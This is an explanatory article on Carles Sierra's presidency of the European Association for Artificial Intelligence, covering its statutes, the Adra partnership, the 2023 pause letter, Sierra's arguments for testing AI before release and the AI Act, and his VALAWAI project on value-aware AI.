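# Carles Sierra as president of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence

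## What is EurAI, and how did Carles Sierra come to lead it?

Carles Sierra is a Spanish computer scientist who studies multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that pursue separate goals and so have to negotiate, trade or cooperate. He directs the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) near Barcelona, part of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). From 2020 to 2024 he was president of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), a federation of Europe's learned societies for AI. The president has few formal powers. Before taking the post, Sierra had spent more than twenty years in comparable roles at conferences, a journal and a regional society.

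### A federation of societies

Researchers founded EurAI in July 1982 in Orsay, France, as the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI). Its first president was Wolfgang Bibel of Germany. According to EurAI's *About* page, a general assembly adopted the current name in 2015. EurAI is a non-profit international association under Belgian law.

EurAI's members are scientific societies, each with at least 25 people active in the field. Individual researchers cannot join. By late 2026 it had 27 member societies. Most countries have one, but Spain has two, the national society (AEPIA) and the Catalan Association for Artificial Intelligence (ACIA), which Sierra once led.

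The charter sets EurAI five aims: to promote the science and technology of AI in Europe, to encourage its teaching, to publish a European journal of information on AI, to sponsor a conference every two years, and to promote the establishment of a European computer network. The last aim is dated, but it remains in the statutes that EurAI revised in 2026. The aims do not include regulation or ethics. The closest provision is a sub-committee for "coordinating and promoting activities inside the European Community", which is loosely worded. Any work that EurAI did on AI policy under Sierra therefore relied on a broad reading of its purpose.

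EurAI's main activity is the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), which began in 1974, before the association was founded. ECAI met every two years until 2022 and became annual in 2023, during Sierra's presidency. The latest edition, the 29th, took place in Bremen in August 2026 jointly with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) (Smith, 2026, *#IJCAI-ECAI 2026*).

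Sierra's term began and ended with ECAI conferences assigned to Santiago de Compostela. The pandemic moved the 2020 edition online, and EurAI gave the city the 2024 edition as well. More than 1,600 people took part in 2024, according to *ECAI 2024 advocates for "public contribution" in AI* (2024), a report from CiTIUS, the university research centre that organised the meeting. Sierra called it the largest edition in memory. That can only be true of in-person meetings, since ECAI 2024's *27th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence* puts the online attendance in 2020 at more than 5,000.

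The rest of EurAI's work is teaching, prizes and modest financial support. Its old website listed the ACAI courses (advanced courses on AI), the journal *AI Communications*, a dissertation award and travel grants. More recently, EurAI has offered travel grants for ESSAI, a European summer school, and sponsored specialist meetings on subjects such as automated machine learning and constraint programming. It also elects Fellows, who have made "significant, sustained contributions" to AI in Europe, in the words of King's College London's *Professor Michael Luck elected fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

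### What a president can and cannot do

The 1992 statutes seem to have applied during Sierra's term. EurAI's *English translation of ECCAI Statutes* is an unofficial version; only the French original had legal force. The next known revision dates from 4 May 2026, well after Sierra had left. The history printed with the new text lists only the change of name between 1988 and 2026. That history is incomplete, since it also omits the 1992 statutes, but there is no sign of another revision between 1992 and 2026.

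Under those rules, the general assembly is the highest body. Each country sends two representatives with one vote each, and if a country has several societies, they must agree on who to send. The assembly approves the budget and accounts, admits and expels members, elects and dismisses the board, and can change the statutes or dissolve the association. Most decisions need a simple majority, with at least half of all votes present or represented. Admitting or expelling a society, dismissing a board member and changing the statutes each need a two-thirds majority.

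The assembly elects a board of at least six members from among the national representatives. Members serve two-year terms, with a limit of three consecutive terms. The board then chooses its own chair, whom EurAI calls its president. If EurAI followed its statutes, the national societies elected Sierra to the board, and the board, rather than the societies, made him president.

A president's most useful power is probably procedural. The president convenes the assembly and sends out the agenda at least a month ahead, and the assembly can decide only on items on that agenda. Two board members, or a third of the representatives, can also call an extraordinary assembly, so a president cannot prevent the members from meeting just by not convening them. The president also chairs the assembly, can call special board meetings and has the casting vote when the board is tied. The board may put the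 president in charge of the association's daily management.

The president can do little alone. Before the 2026 statutes, acts that commit the association needed the signatures of both the president and the vice-president. The president may now sign with any one director. The president cannot admit a society or adopt a budget, and has no say over who sits on the board beyond any vote he or she has as a national representative.

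The 1992 statutes have no article on public statements. Their two-signature requirement most naturally covers contracts and other legal acts, rather than open letters or newspaper interviews. In practice the president dealt with the press, and EurAI's *Press* page directed journalists to Sierra by name and title. No written rule set out when he was speaking for the association, so it matters to separate association positions, which EurAI issued or endorsed as a body, from personal statements, which Sierra signed or made as an individual, even where his EurAI title appears beside his name.

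### The dates of the presidency

EurAI's general assembly elected a board of nine in September 2020, with Sierra as president, according to the *Board Composition* page on EurAI's old website. He followed Barry O'Sullivan of Ireland, who had served since 2018. Holger Hoos, a machine-learning researcher at RWTH Aachen University, was also on the 2020 board and later succeeded Sierra as president.

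Sierra served as president for four years. EurAI's list of former presidents shows that the four people before him, Patrick Doherty, Michael Wooldridge, Gerhard Lakemeyer and O'Sullivan, served two years each. Sierra's tenure was long only by the standard of the preceding decade, since the four presidents between 1996 and 2012 all served four years, as Bibel had at the start. For a second two-year term, Sierra also needed the assembly to re-elect him to the board. EurAI's lists don't show whether anyone else wanted the post.

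The end of Sierra's term is harder to date. CiTIUS still named him as president on 24 October 2024, at the close of ECAI in Santiago, and EurAI lists his presidency as ending in 2024, so Hoos should have taken over in the last ten weeks of that year. RWTH Aachen University's *Press kit* (2024), from December, still described Hoos as EurAI's vice-president. If that title was current, the change came at the very end of the year, but the kit may have been out of date. Hoos's undated biography, *General information*, lists the EurAI presidency alongside the chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories formerly called CLAIRE.

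### The posts that led there

Sierra began research in AI in 1985 and received a doctorate in computer science in Barcelona in 1989. He first worked on expert systems and reasoning under uncertainty. From the 1990s he studied how software agents can bargain, argue, bid in auctions and decide whom to trust, and how to design "electronic institutions", the shared rules for their interactions. *Carles Sierra García*, a 2022 conference biography from The Future of Living, lists more recent interests in explainable AI, education and "value engineering", the attempt to build human values into the design of autonomous agents.

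His first leading post in a learned society was at ACIA, which is a member of EurAI. He was president of ACIA from 1998 to 2002, and at other times its treasurer, for eight years in all. EurAI elected him a Fellow in 2005.

Over the same years he ran several large scientific meetings. He was general chair of the Autonomous Agents conference in Barcelona in 2000. At its successor AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, he was programme chair in 2004 and general chair in 2009. At IJCAI, which covers the whole of AI, he was local chair in Barcelona in 2011 and programme chair in Melbourne in 2017. A programme chair oversees the selection of papers, so the Melbourne post gave him a prominent role well outside his specialism. He was also editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* from 2014 to 2019, according to TU Wien's biography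 *Carles Sierra*.

He became director of IIIA-CSIC in 2019, according to Fundació Bofill's *Carles Sierra* profile, and that year received the Autonomous Agents Research Award from the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI. He became president of EurAI in 2020 while remaining director of IIIA-CSIC.

There is no record of why the board chose him, but his experience may explain it. By 2020 he had led a member society, organised major conferences in the field and headed a national research institute. None of these posts was in government or regulation, although he had reviewed research proposals for the European Commission and worked as a researcher on many EU-funded projects.

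### After the presidency

EurAI gave Sierra its Distinguished Service Award in 2025, for contributions to AI in Europe "over nearly four decades". The citation in EurAI's *Distinguished Service Award 2025* covers his research, the conferences and several European projects, including VALAWAI, a project on values in AI that he coordinated. It mentions that he had recently left the presidency but lists no particular achievement from his time in office. The award is good evidence of his standing among colleagues, but it reveals little about what he did as president, especially since it came from the body he had just led.

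His other main task, which he began before becoming president, was to work on the CSIC's plans for AI. He and Sara Degli Esposti coordinated a white paper on AI, robotics and data science, which more than 70 CSIC researchers wrote between 2018 and 2020. It was one of 14 volumes on the research challenges of the coming decade, and esmartcity.es (2021) reported its publication in July 2021. He later coordinated an internal report that compared the AI strategies of other institutions with the state of the field in Spain and at the CSIC.

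The CSIC's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 built on these studies. The council approved it in 2025 and presented it on 18 November at a meeting of public research organisations in Ottawa, where Sierra accompanied the CSIC's president, Eloísa del Pino, according to a CSIC press release (2025). The published text (CSIC, 2026) lists two other people as coordinators and Sierra as one of four collaborators. The strategy covers only the CSIC, which has some 17,000 staff and 120 centres. It deals with research, training, computing and the use of AI in administration, and refers to the European Commission's principles of honesty, respect, reliability and responsibility.

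### The AI Act in the same years

The European Union's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, took shape almost entirely while Sierra was president. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, seven months after his first board was elected. That year EurAI and four other bodies founded Adra, the Commission's private partner in a research programme on AI, data and robotics. The law was still under negotiation in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a six-month halt to training models stronger than GPT-4. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, about two months before the conference in Santiago.

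## What did EurAI do on AI policy and ethics while Sierra was president?

Under Sierra, EurAI did most of its policy work through bodies it shared with others. It helped found Adra, which advises the European Commission on research funding, and in 2023 it supported a call for public investment in European AI models. Two members of Sierra's board, Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University and Holger Hoos, were its visible representatives in both cases. Sierra's own work on AI ethics in these years went mainly into VALAWAI, a research project he led for the CSIC, not for EurAI.

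### Adra and its partnership with the Commission

Adra grew out of a joint research agenda that EurAI wrote with the machine-learning network ELLIS, the robotics association euRobotics, CLAIRE and the Big Data Value Association (BDVA). They released it in September 2020, the same month the general assembly elected Sierra's board, so EurAI did most of its work on the agenda under his predecessor. The five bodies founded Adra on 21 May 2021. On 23 June Adra signed a memorandum of understanding with the Commission, according to CLAIRE's *The European Commission and the newly established AI, Data and Robotics Association* (2021).

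The memorandum created a "co-programmed partnership", one of 11 that the Commission approved that month (ERA Portal Austria, *Co-programmed partnerships*). In such a partnership, the Commission and a mostly private partner agree on research priorities, and the Commission then funds projects through open calls in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Adra represents the private side, although its members include universities and research institutes as well as companies.

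The partners announced a joint investment of 2.6 billion euros between 2021 and 2030, half from Horizon Europe and half from private sources, according to Adra's *European Commission and the AI, Data and Robotics Association sign partnership* (2021). *Partnership on AI, Data, and Robotics*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, overstates the commitment by treating the sum as a budget. Under the European Commission's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Co-programmed European Partnership* (2021), each side only "envisages" spending up to 1.3 billion euros, and the agreement is not legally binding. The private half consists of contributions in kind, such as the costs that participants bear themselves in EU-funded projects, so Adra never had a fund of 2.6 billion euros to distribute.

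Adra has an advisory role, suggesting priorities and topics for calls, which the Commission undertakes to "duly take into account". The topics then go through the EU's committee procedure, in which member states have a say. The Commission and Adra co-chair the Partnership Board, which steers the partnership's work. One of the partnership's nine operational objectives is to "work towards aligning legal frameworks, standards & regulation", but most of the others concern research, skills and the use of AI by industry.

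Ethics had a limited place in this work. Adra's *Articles of Association* (2022) allow it to contribute to policy and to address "ethical, legal and societal" issues. Its stated purposes also include fostering "a positive perception" of AI, data and robotics, so Adra promotes the technology as well as advising on it.

The best evidence that the advice had an effect comes from Heintz, who in September 2023 was on Adra's board and led its working group on Horizon Europe calls for digital technology, industry and space. He told WASP, a Swedish research programme in which he is a director, that month that the group had obtained "an entirely new call based on what we believed was needed". This is one participant's account, and Heintz did not identify the call, but it suggests that Adra could influence which research the EU funded.

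### EurAI's influence inside Adra

Adra's five founders appointed its first board of 18 directors. CLAIRE named two of its officers among them, Emanuela Girardi and Morten Irgens, and Irgens became a vice-president of Adra. EurAI's appointees are harder to identify. Heintz is the most likely, since he spoke for EurAI in the launch announcement as its "Director of EU Affairs". The presidents of BDVA and euRobotics spoke for their associations in the same announcement, but Sierra did not appear in it.

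Founding members had influence at the start because the 2022 articles required the founding board to agree unanimously on the annual plan, the internal regulations, the budget and any proposal to change the articles. Any director from EurAI could therefore have blocked a decision on those matters.

This changed when Adra's members elected a new board, on 2 March 2023 according to NL AIC (2023), a Dutch AI coalition. EurAI kept one vote in Adra's general assembly, the same as any company or university with voting rights. That vote may have had little effect, because an ordinary resolution needs a majority among the industry members and another among the research members. The articles class the founders as "strategic members", who belong to neither group.

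Candidates for the elected board also needed a nomination from an industry or research member. Heintz kept a seat, but PAL Robotics' *The AI, Data and Robotics Association* lists him under Linköping University. So EurAI seems to have lost its formal influence over Adra midway through Sierra's presidency, though it still had a colleague on the board.

### The "Beyond ChatGPT" call

EurAI made its clearest policy endorsement of the period in June 2023. On 25 May, HumanE-AI-Net, an EU-funded network of 53 institutions, had held an afternoon meeting at the European Parliament on how Europe could take the lead in generative AI. CLAIRE and several research networks helped organise it, but CLAIRE's *Beyond ChatGPT* does not list EurAI among the organisers. The programme covered the draft AI Act and whether some areas of AI research needed a moratorium, according to *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023), an announcement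 from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

On 12 June the speakers published a call to action, IRCAI's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023). IRCAI is a research centre in Ljubljana under the auspices of UNESCO. The call lists EurAI as a supporter, along with CLAIRE, HumanE-AI-Net, UNESCO and others.

The authors argue that large generative models contain "comprehensive, flexible world models" learned from vast amounts of online data, and that most advanced AI will soon build on this technology. They conclude that whoever controls it will control AI, and with it the future of science and engineering. In 2023 US companies owned the most capable models and the only ones in wide use, so Europeans could only license them.

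The authors fear economic dependence, which they compare to the disruption of Europe's energy supply after Russia invaded Ukraine, and want governments to act before it becomes hard to reverse. They also fear a loss of cultural independence. They argue that because a model encodes "values and views of the world", long reliance on American or Chinese models could eventually break European values, especially solidarity and democracy.

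They ask the EU institutions and national governments to fund a large shared facility, with computing power, data and support staff, to train European models that match or exceed the best in the world. They do not specify an amount or a timetable. They do not think regulation can protect European values and interests without leadership in research. They want the models to comply with EU regulation by design, work in many languages, take account of cultural differences, avoid discrimination and respect human rights. The models' governance should benefit all of Europe, not only those with a stake in a few global technology companies.

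The economic argument is stronger, because Europe did depend on a few foreign suppliers, and a supplier can raise prices or withdraw a service. The argument about values lacks evidence that training a model in Europe would change its values much, and a European model would presumably learn from much of the same online text. The argument would need evidence that the choices developers make after training on that text, such as which answers to reward, differ enough between continents to matter.

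The call also contains little about safety. It proposes research into the models' weaknesses and effects on society but does not address the moratorium that was on the meeting's programme. Less than three months after the pause letter, EurAI was supporting a plan to build larger models in Europe as soon as possible.

Sierra is not among the call's 17 authors. IRCAI reported that the speakers signed it, so he probably did not speak at the Parliament either. Hoos signed as the representative of both CLAIRE and EurAI, and Heintz as coordinator of the research network TAILOR. EurAI supported the call as a body, so the support counts as an association position. There is no record of how EurAI reached the decision or whether Sierra had a part in it.

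### A quieter body than CLAIRE or ELLIS

EurAI seems to have published no position on the AI Act, general-purpose models or autonomous weapons between September 2020 and the end of 2024. Its partners in Adra were more outspoken. ELLIS has a web page of open letters on AI, including one from the open-source group LAION and several research institutions warning the European Parliament that the draft AI Act could harm open-source research.

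Two weeks after the "Beyond ChatGPT" call, CLAIRE under its own name published *AI made in Europe* (2023), a statement that Europe had invested too little in AI and with too little focus. In the full text, CLAIRE (2023) wrote that AI was "too important to leave to industry alone". CLAIRE had argued since 2018 for a "CERN for AI", a central public laboratory modelled on the particle-physics centre near Geneva. In a separate plan, CLAIRE and euRobotics put the cost of such an effort at 100 billion euros over six years.

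EurAI did not co-author that plan. The announcement lists EurAI as a supporter of CLAIRE's general "vision", along with the European Space Agency and the American AI association AAAI. It gives no date for that support, which may predate Sierra's term, so the listing is weak evidence that EurAI supported spending 100 billion euros.

EurAI may have left so much to CLAIRE because their leadership overlapped. Hoos sat on EurAI's board and chaired CLAIRE, where he could argue for public investment without first persuading some thirty national societies. The two bodies became closer in public after he succeeded Sierra. Hoos moderated their joint panel on the future of European AI at the 2025 conference, according to ECAI's *EurAI & CAIRNE Event* (2025).

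### Sierra's research networks

Sierra took part in several of the EU projects that linked this circle of researchers to policy. EurAI lists TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4EU (a project to build a shared European platform for AI tools) among those he "participated in and led", but does not specify his role in each. Heintz coordinated TAILOR, and Paul Lukowicz, a computer scientist in Kaiserslautern, coordinated HumanE-AI-Net.

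TAILOR had the most direct route to policymakers. It began in September 2020 to develop frameworks and guidelines for trustworthy AI, and Heintz described it as a consultative group to the Commission that also had indirect influence through Adra. Sierra took part in TAILOR, but that does not show that he personally advised policymakers.

His role in VALAWAI is much clearer. The Hospital del Mar Medical Research Institute (2022), a project partner in Barcelona, identified him as the project's leader when it announced the grant. The European Innovation Council, which funds early-stage technology for the EU, contributed 3.93 million euros, and the CSIC coordinated the project.

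VALAWAI, Sierra's main project on ethics, was an attempt to build ethics into software. Its subject is "value-aware" AI, which would have a component that functions as a person's moral consciousness does. The component would acquire and maintain a system of values, use it to judge whether an action is morally acceptable, and recognise the values of the people it deals with. *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, the project's entry in the EU's research database CORDIS, rules out proposing new guidelines or regulation because others were already working on them.

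The design draws on the global neuronal workspace, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. In that theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at the same time, and information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them at once. VALAWAI's researchers are building a "reflective" version for machines, which should be able to examine its own behaviour and justify it in moral terms. They think carefully selected data is not enough to align a system.

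They have also proposed ways to measure value awareness. One uses conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), which is how much an observer who already knows Z can learn about X from Y. The researchers apply it to the parts of a system to assess how well they work together. A high score would show that the parts depend on one another, but a system with bad values could score just as high. The team therefore has separate measures for how well a set of norms fits given values and for how users perceive the system.

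The results up to March 2025 were modest. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the researchers found that the moral values people express on social media help distinguish the viewpoints in a debate on immigration. They gave a conversational robot the ability to see and described six interactions with it, enough to demonstrate it but not to test it. In medicine, they were developing tools to show doctors how far a treatment protocol agrees with stated values. They were still preparing their experiments on the harms of existing AI.

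Sierra (2026) later made a larger claim for the approach in a book chapter, *Máquinas que saben lo que importa* ("Machines that know what matters"). The chapter presents AI as able to go beyond carrying out rules and to understand, adapt to and contribute to human moral life. He offers the applications in social media, care robots and clinical decisions as proof that this is feasible. The 2025 results support a narrower conclusion, that software can represent values and report on them in a few settings.

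### Ethics and policy at EurAI's conferences

ECAI included some activities on these subjects. Osman, a scientist at Sierra's institute and in VALAWAI, and the AI researcher Luc Steels organised a track on value engineering at one of the ECAI 2024 workshops (Osman, 2024). CLAIRE also held an event at ECAI on the future of European AI on 4 September 2020, according to its *Top news*, but this was at the changeover between presidents, so it is weak evidence about Sierra's term.

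The same conference hosted a workshop on the history of European AI. The idea came from informal conversations among researchers in HumanE-AI-Net. In 2023 EurAI's board invited proposals for a project to document that history, but none secured funding, according to Cortés, Bugarín and Barrué (2024), in *The Workshop on the History of Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. The organisers then pursued the idea through a workshop, with the board's help. Ulises Cortés had joined the board with Sierra in 2020.

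Most of the papers are about the early years of research in places such as Edinburgh, Paris and Portugal. The board also supported a draft timeline that does cover policy, running from the first research to recent regulation. The organisers single out the EU's 2018 AI strategy and 2019 ethics guidelines as crucial steps. They describe Europe as "a global leader in responsible AI governance", but they don't recommend what it should do next.

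## What did Sierra say about AI risk and regulation while president?

Sierra's main public act on AI risk as president was to sign the pause letter in March 2023. Soon afterwards he said he was worried about companies releasing products that nobody had properly evaluated, and he compared AI with medicines, which regulators approve only after trials. In a later essay he argued that communities of users should help decide how AI systems behave. These were all personal statements, although his EurAI title appeared beside his name on the letter.

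### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if this did not happen quickly.

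During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for longer-term measures, including specialised regulators, tracking of the most capable systems, watermarks on synthetic content, a certification system, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

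The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" cited both near and distant dangers as reasons for a pause. Its questions included whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace them. People with quite different worries could therefore sign it, and it eventually collected 31,810 signatures.

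*Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (Losey, 2023) includes a partial list of signatories, copied a week after the petition was published. Sierra is among the first thirty names, listed as director of IIIA-CSIC, president of EurAI, research professor at the CSIC and EurAI fellow. The next name is Ramón López de Mántaras, the founder of IIIA-CSIC.

Other leading figures in EurAI signed without mentioning any office there. Ulises Cortés, a board member, signed as a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya. Gerhard Lakemeyer, a former president, signed as a professor in Aachen and a EurAI Fellow. Holger Hoos, then on the board and later Sierra's successor, discussed his signature in the Humboldt Foundation interview *Europe must invest in AI*.

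Their signatures show that several of EurAI's leaders supported a pause, but do not make the letter an association position. People signed as individuals and used their titles, including Sierra's presidency, as credentials. For example, the roboticist Marco Dorigo listed his EurAI fellowship among his honours, and Luc Steels listed his EurAI Distinguished Service Award.

The timing also makes a formal decision by EurAI's members unlikely, because the general assembly needs a month's notice and Sierra's name was on the list within a week. The board could have acted faster, but there is no sign that it did. When EurAI supported the "Beyond ChatGPT" call that June, IRCAI listed the association itself as a supporter.

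Someone who read only the list of signatories could still have thought that Sierra signed on EurAI's behalf. His title gave his signature more weight, and EurAI does not seem to have endorsed the letter or distanced itself from it.

### Sierra's reasons

Sierra explained his signature in an April 2023 interview with the Spanish news agency EFE. The Chilean newspaper El Mercurio de Antofagasta carried the interview. EFE introduced him as director of the CSIC's AI institute and did not mention EurAI.

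Sierra spoke of "a growing concern about this kind of arms race" between technology companies. He denied that this was catastrophism. He said the companies were racing because they had invested a great deal of money, wanted to earn it back and were fighting over the largest share of the market. In the process, he said, they were "not being very prudent".

Sierra's main complaint was the lack of evaluation, without which nobody could know what effects the technology would have. He compared AI with medicines, which take years to approve and must first go through three phases of clinical trials. AI companies, he said, were releasing new versions about once a month and offering them to everyone at once instead of sector by sector.

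Sierra thought releasing generative AI systems early was risky because they are built to give plausible, human-sounding answers, which are not necessarily true. He was particularly worried about giving teenagers a system that could generate disinformation. He accepted that generative AI could also bring benefits.

Sierra proposed a clear code of professional ethics as a remedy. The EU, the OECD and institutions in the United States and Britain had already published good-practice documents, but he wanted a worldwide, robust and transparent code. He was in touch with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped promote the pause letter, about how to create one. No such code seems to have resulted.

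### Regulation without a ban

In the same interview Sierra said, "No estoy de acuerdo en prohibir, pero sí en regular" ("I don't agree with banning, but I do with regulating"). This seems odd, since he had just signed a call for a moratorium.

The two positions are compatible if he meant a permanent or general ban. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the pause would not stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market, but only the training of models larger than GPT-4, and for a limited time. But a government moratorium is still a temporary ban, so Sierra had supported at least that as a last resort.

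More seriously, the pause did not match his complaint. He objected to the release of untested systems to the public, and the systems he had in mind were already in use. A halt to training larger models would have left ChatGPT available. Drug regulators allow companies to develop new compounds but not to sell a medicine until the evidence is good enough. Applied to AI, this approach would let laboratories train what they like but require approval before release.

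The letter's requests for independent audits and certification are much closer to what Sierra wanted. He may have signed mainly to support those requests, or to draw attention to the problem. His reason isn't clear from the interview.

### Objections in Spain

Spanish researchers disagreed sharply about the letter. Nuria Oliver, scientific director of the ELLIS research unit in Alicante, criticised it in *El País* on 3 May. In *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, Oliver (2023) objected that the threshold was vague, because OpenAI had disclosed too little about GPT-4 for outsiders to tell what counted as more powerful. She also thought six months was far too short to develop a system of governance, since the EU had already spent two years on the AI Act.

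Sierra's deeper objection was to the thinking behind the letter, which he traced to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should carry great weight in moral decisions. He argued that longtermism draws attention away from people harmed today. Among those harms he listed privacy violations, low pay for the workers who label training data, discrimination, carbon emissions, invented content and the concentration of power in a few companies.

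Oliver was right that the letter omits several of these, including privacy and the treatment of data workers. But it does cover propaganda, untruth and the power of "unelected tech leaders", so it was not only about the distant future. Her criticism applies better to the letter than to Sierra's reasons for signing it, because he too talked about false content and commercial pressure, and did not mention superintelligence in the interview.

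Her point about time is harder for him to answer. If AI needs something like clinical trials, and those take years, six months would not be nearly enough.

*El Mundo* had reported other objections on 4 April in *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (Terrasa, 2023). The physicist José Ignacio Latorre shared the concern that society was unprepared, but he wanted lawmakers to speed up rather than researchers to slow down. Óscar Cordón, an AI professor in Granada, compared worrying about superintelligence at that point to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also suspected that some of the companies behind the letter were losing the race, which is a poor explanation for why people who run public research institutes signed it.

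The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh told the paper that a moratorium made little sense because people would find ways around it. This is a serious practical objection, because the signatories asked for a verifiable pause but did not explain in the letter how anyone would verify it.

Cortés defended the letter in the same report, asking readers to imagine someone leaving a thousand uncertified cars in Madrid for anyone to drive, including children, with no licence required. Like Sierra's comparison with medicines, this supports checking products before the public can use them more than it supports halting research.

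Hoos answered the complaint about six months most directly, telling the Humboldt Foundation that more time would be better but that holding back development for so long was unrealistic. The purpose of the break was to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out what rules they needed. He thought the important thing was that the letter had started a public debate about whether people wanted to let the technology "run wild".

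That is a reasonable defence of signing, but it is close to an admission that the pause was unlikely. Hoos also wanted Europe to build publicly developed language models that could compete with GPT-4, and proposed a research centre costing about 10 billion euros. This plan is consistent with a pause only if Europe used the pause to make its own models safer, or started the work after the pause ended.

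### Testing before release and the AI Act

The letter reached the people drafting the AI Act. In April 2023 a group of members of the European Parliament (2023) wrote that they shared some of its concerns but rejected some of its more alarmist statements. The Act was meant for specific high-risk uses, and they now wanted additional rules for powerful general-purpose systems. They also cited how quickly these systems were improving and the public's access to them, so the letter was at most one influence among several.

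The final law contains such rules, but they are much weaker than the rules for medicines, which Sierra used as a comparison. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and must assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents, much as drug companies report side effects after a medicine goes on sale. But the developers do most of this work themselves and do not need an agency's approval before releasing a model.

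The Next Web (August 2026) reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the Commission has to find a reason to act against a model, whereas a drug company has to convince the regulator before it sells anything.

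The Act comes closer to Sierra's idea in its rules for systems in high-risk areas such as recruitment and education. Developers will have to show that such a system meets the legal requirements before they put it on the market, though in many cases they may assess it themselves. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). More than three years after the interview, Europe requires testing of the largest models but has nothing like clinical trials.

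### Who should decide how AI behaves?

Sierra set out his views at greater length in *Reflexiones sobre los Sistemas Actuales de Inteligencia Artificial* ("Reflections on Current Artificial Intelligence Systems"), an essay for the University of Málaga journal *Encuentros en la Biología*. He wrote that the European Parliament had "recently passed" the AI law. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 and the final text in March 2024. He was president on both dates, so he almost certainly wrote the essay in office, probably in 2024. He signed it with his institute's name, not his EurAI title.

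Sierra's account of the law was out of date. He described it as defining AI by a list of techniques, such as machine learning, logic and statistics. The Commission proposed that list in 2021, but legislators dropped it. The final Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

The essay's central question is who should decide how AI applications work. Sierra thought this question applied to ordinary features as well as large issues such as privacy and security. He did not want "a few engineers far removed from the cultural and social context" to make these choices.

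Sierra used a moral dilemma to show why individuals should not decide alone. A nurse could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and using the organs. Most people reject this, but Sierra cited studies in which a significant number of psychopaths would do it without remorse. Someone with an unusual moral outlook might likewise shape an AI system that millions of people use, so he concluded that communities should be involved in deciding how to use technology.

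He described a "social contract" between technology and communities of users. It would define which rights people give up to technology and what benefits they get in return. Developers would build a community's values into its systems and let the systems adapt to local needs. This is close to the aim of VALAWAI, and to Sierra's much older work on rules for software agents.

The argument is a good reason not to leave moral choices to one person, but it does not show that communities will choose well. Sierra gave the example of a user who asked ChatGPT for a program to judge, from race and gender, whether someone would be a good scientist, and got a blatantly biased one. A community with the same prejudice could deliberately build it into a system. The essay does not explain who belongs to a community, how its members would reach a decision or what protection a minority would have.

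It is also unclear who the other party to the contract would be. Software cannot agree to terms or answer for breaking them, so in practice the contract would have to bind the companies that make it. That would again involve regulation, which Sierra considered necessary but slow. He gave the example of the AI Act's rule that a system must disclose to users that it is an AI. The rule does not stop a student from copying the output and handing it in as their own. He mentioned other scientists' proposal that companies develop tools to identify AI-generated text alongside the systems that produce it.

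Sierra was inconsistent about whether to blame AI or the people who use it. He wrote that the problem with fake news was how people use AI, not AI itself. But he also described how ChatGPT had falsely accused a professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. He called this a systemic issue, because such models work with probability, not truth. In that case the fault was in the product, which is a stronger argument for testing before release than the risk of malicious users.

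Sierra wrote in the essay that current systems "fundamentally lack the ability to reason", even with the patches developers had added, a claim that has aged badly. In his example, Bob overtakes the runner in tenth place near the end of a marathon. Bob is now tenth, but Sierra thought a language model might get this wrong because it does not build a mental model of the race.

This was a common view at the time, when models often failed at simple puzzles. By September 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, though some mathematicians accused it of plagiarism, according to SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). Sierra judged models by the answers they gave, and by that standard they can now reason, though people can still debate whether they represent a situation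 as humans do.

### Talks and later statements

TU Wien also listed Sierra as "President EurAI" on its speaker page for a programme on digital humanism, but his biography there covers his research and appointments, not his views on AI risk or regulation.

He seems to have made few public statements on AI risk since leaving office. His 2026 book chapter on machines and values continues the essay's argument, but it is more about how to design AI than how to regulate it.

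López de Mántaras, who had signed the pause letter with Sierra, took part in a press briefing in September 2026 after several heads of AI companies called for a halt to development. Sierra was not one of the three speakers. López de Mántaras told SMC Spain that such warnings were partly marketing, partly distraction and partly an attempt to avoid responsibility. He thought braking development was not enough and wanted developers to turn to more specific, transparent and controllable systems. Sierra made a similar point about commercial motives in 2023, but it is not known whether he agrees with the rest.
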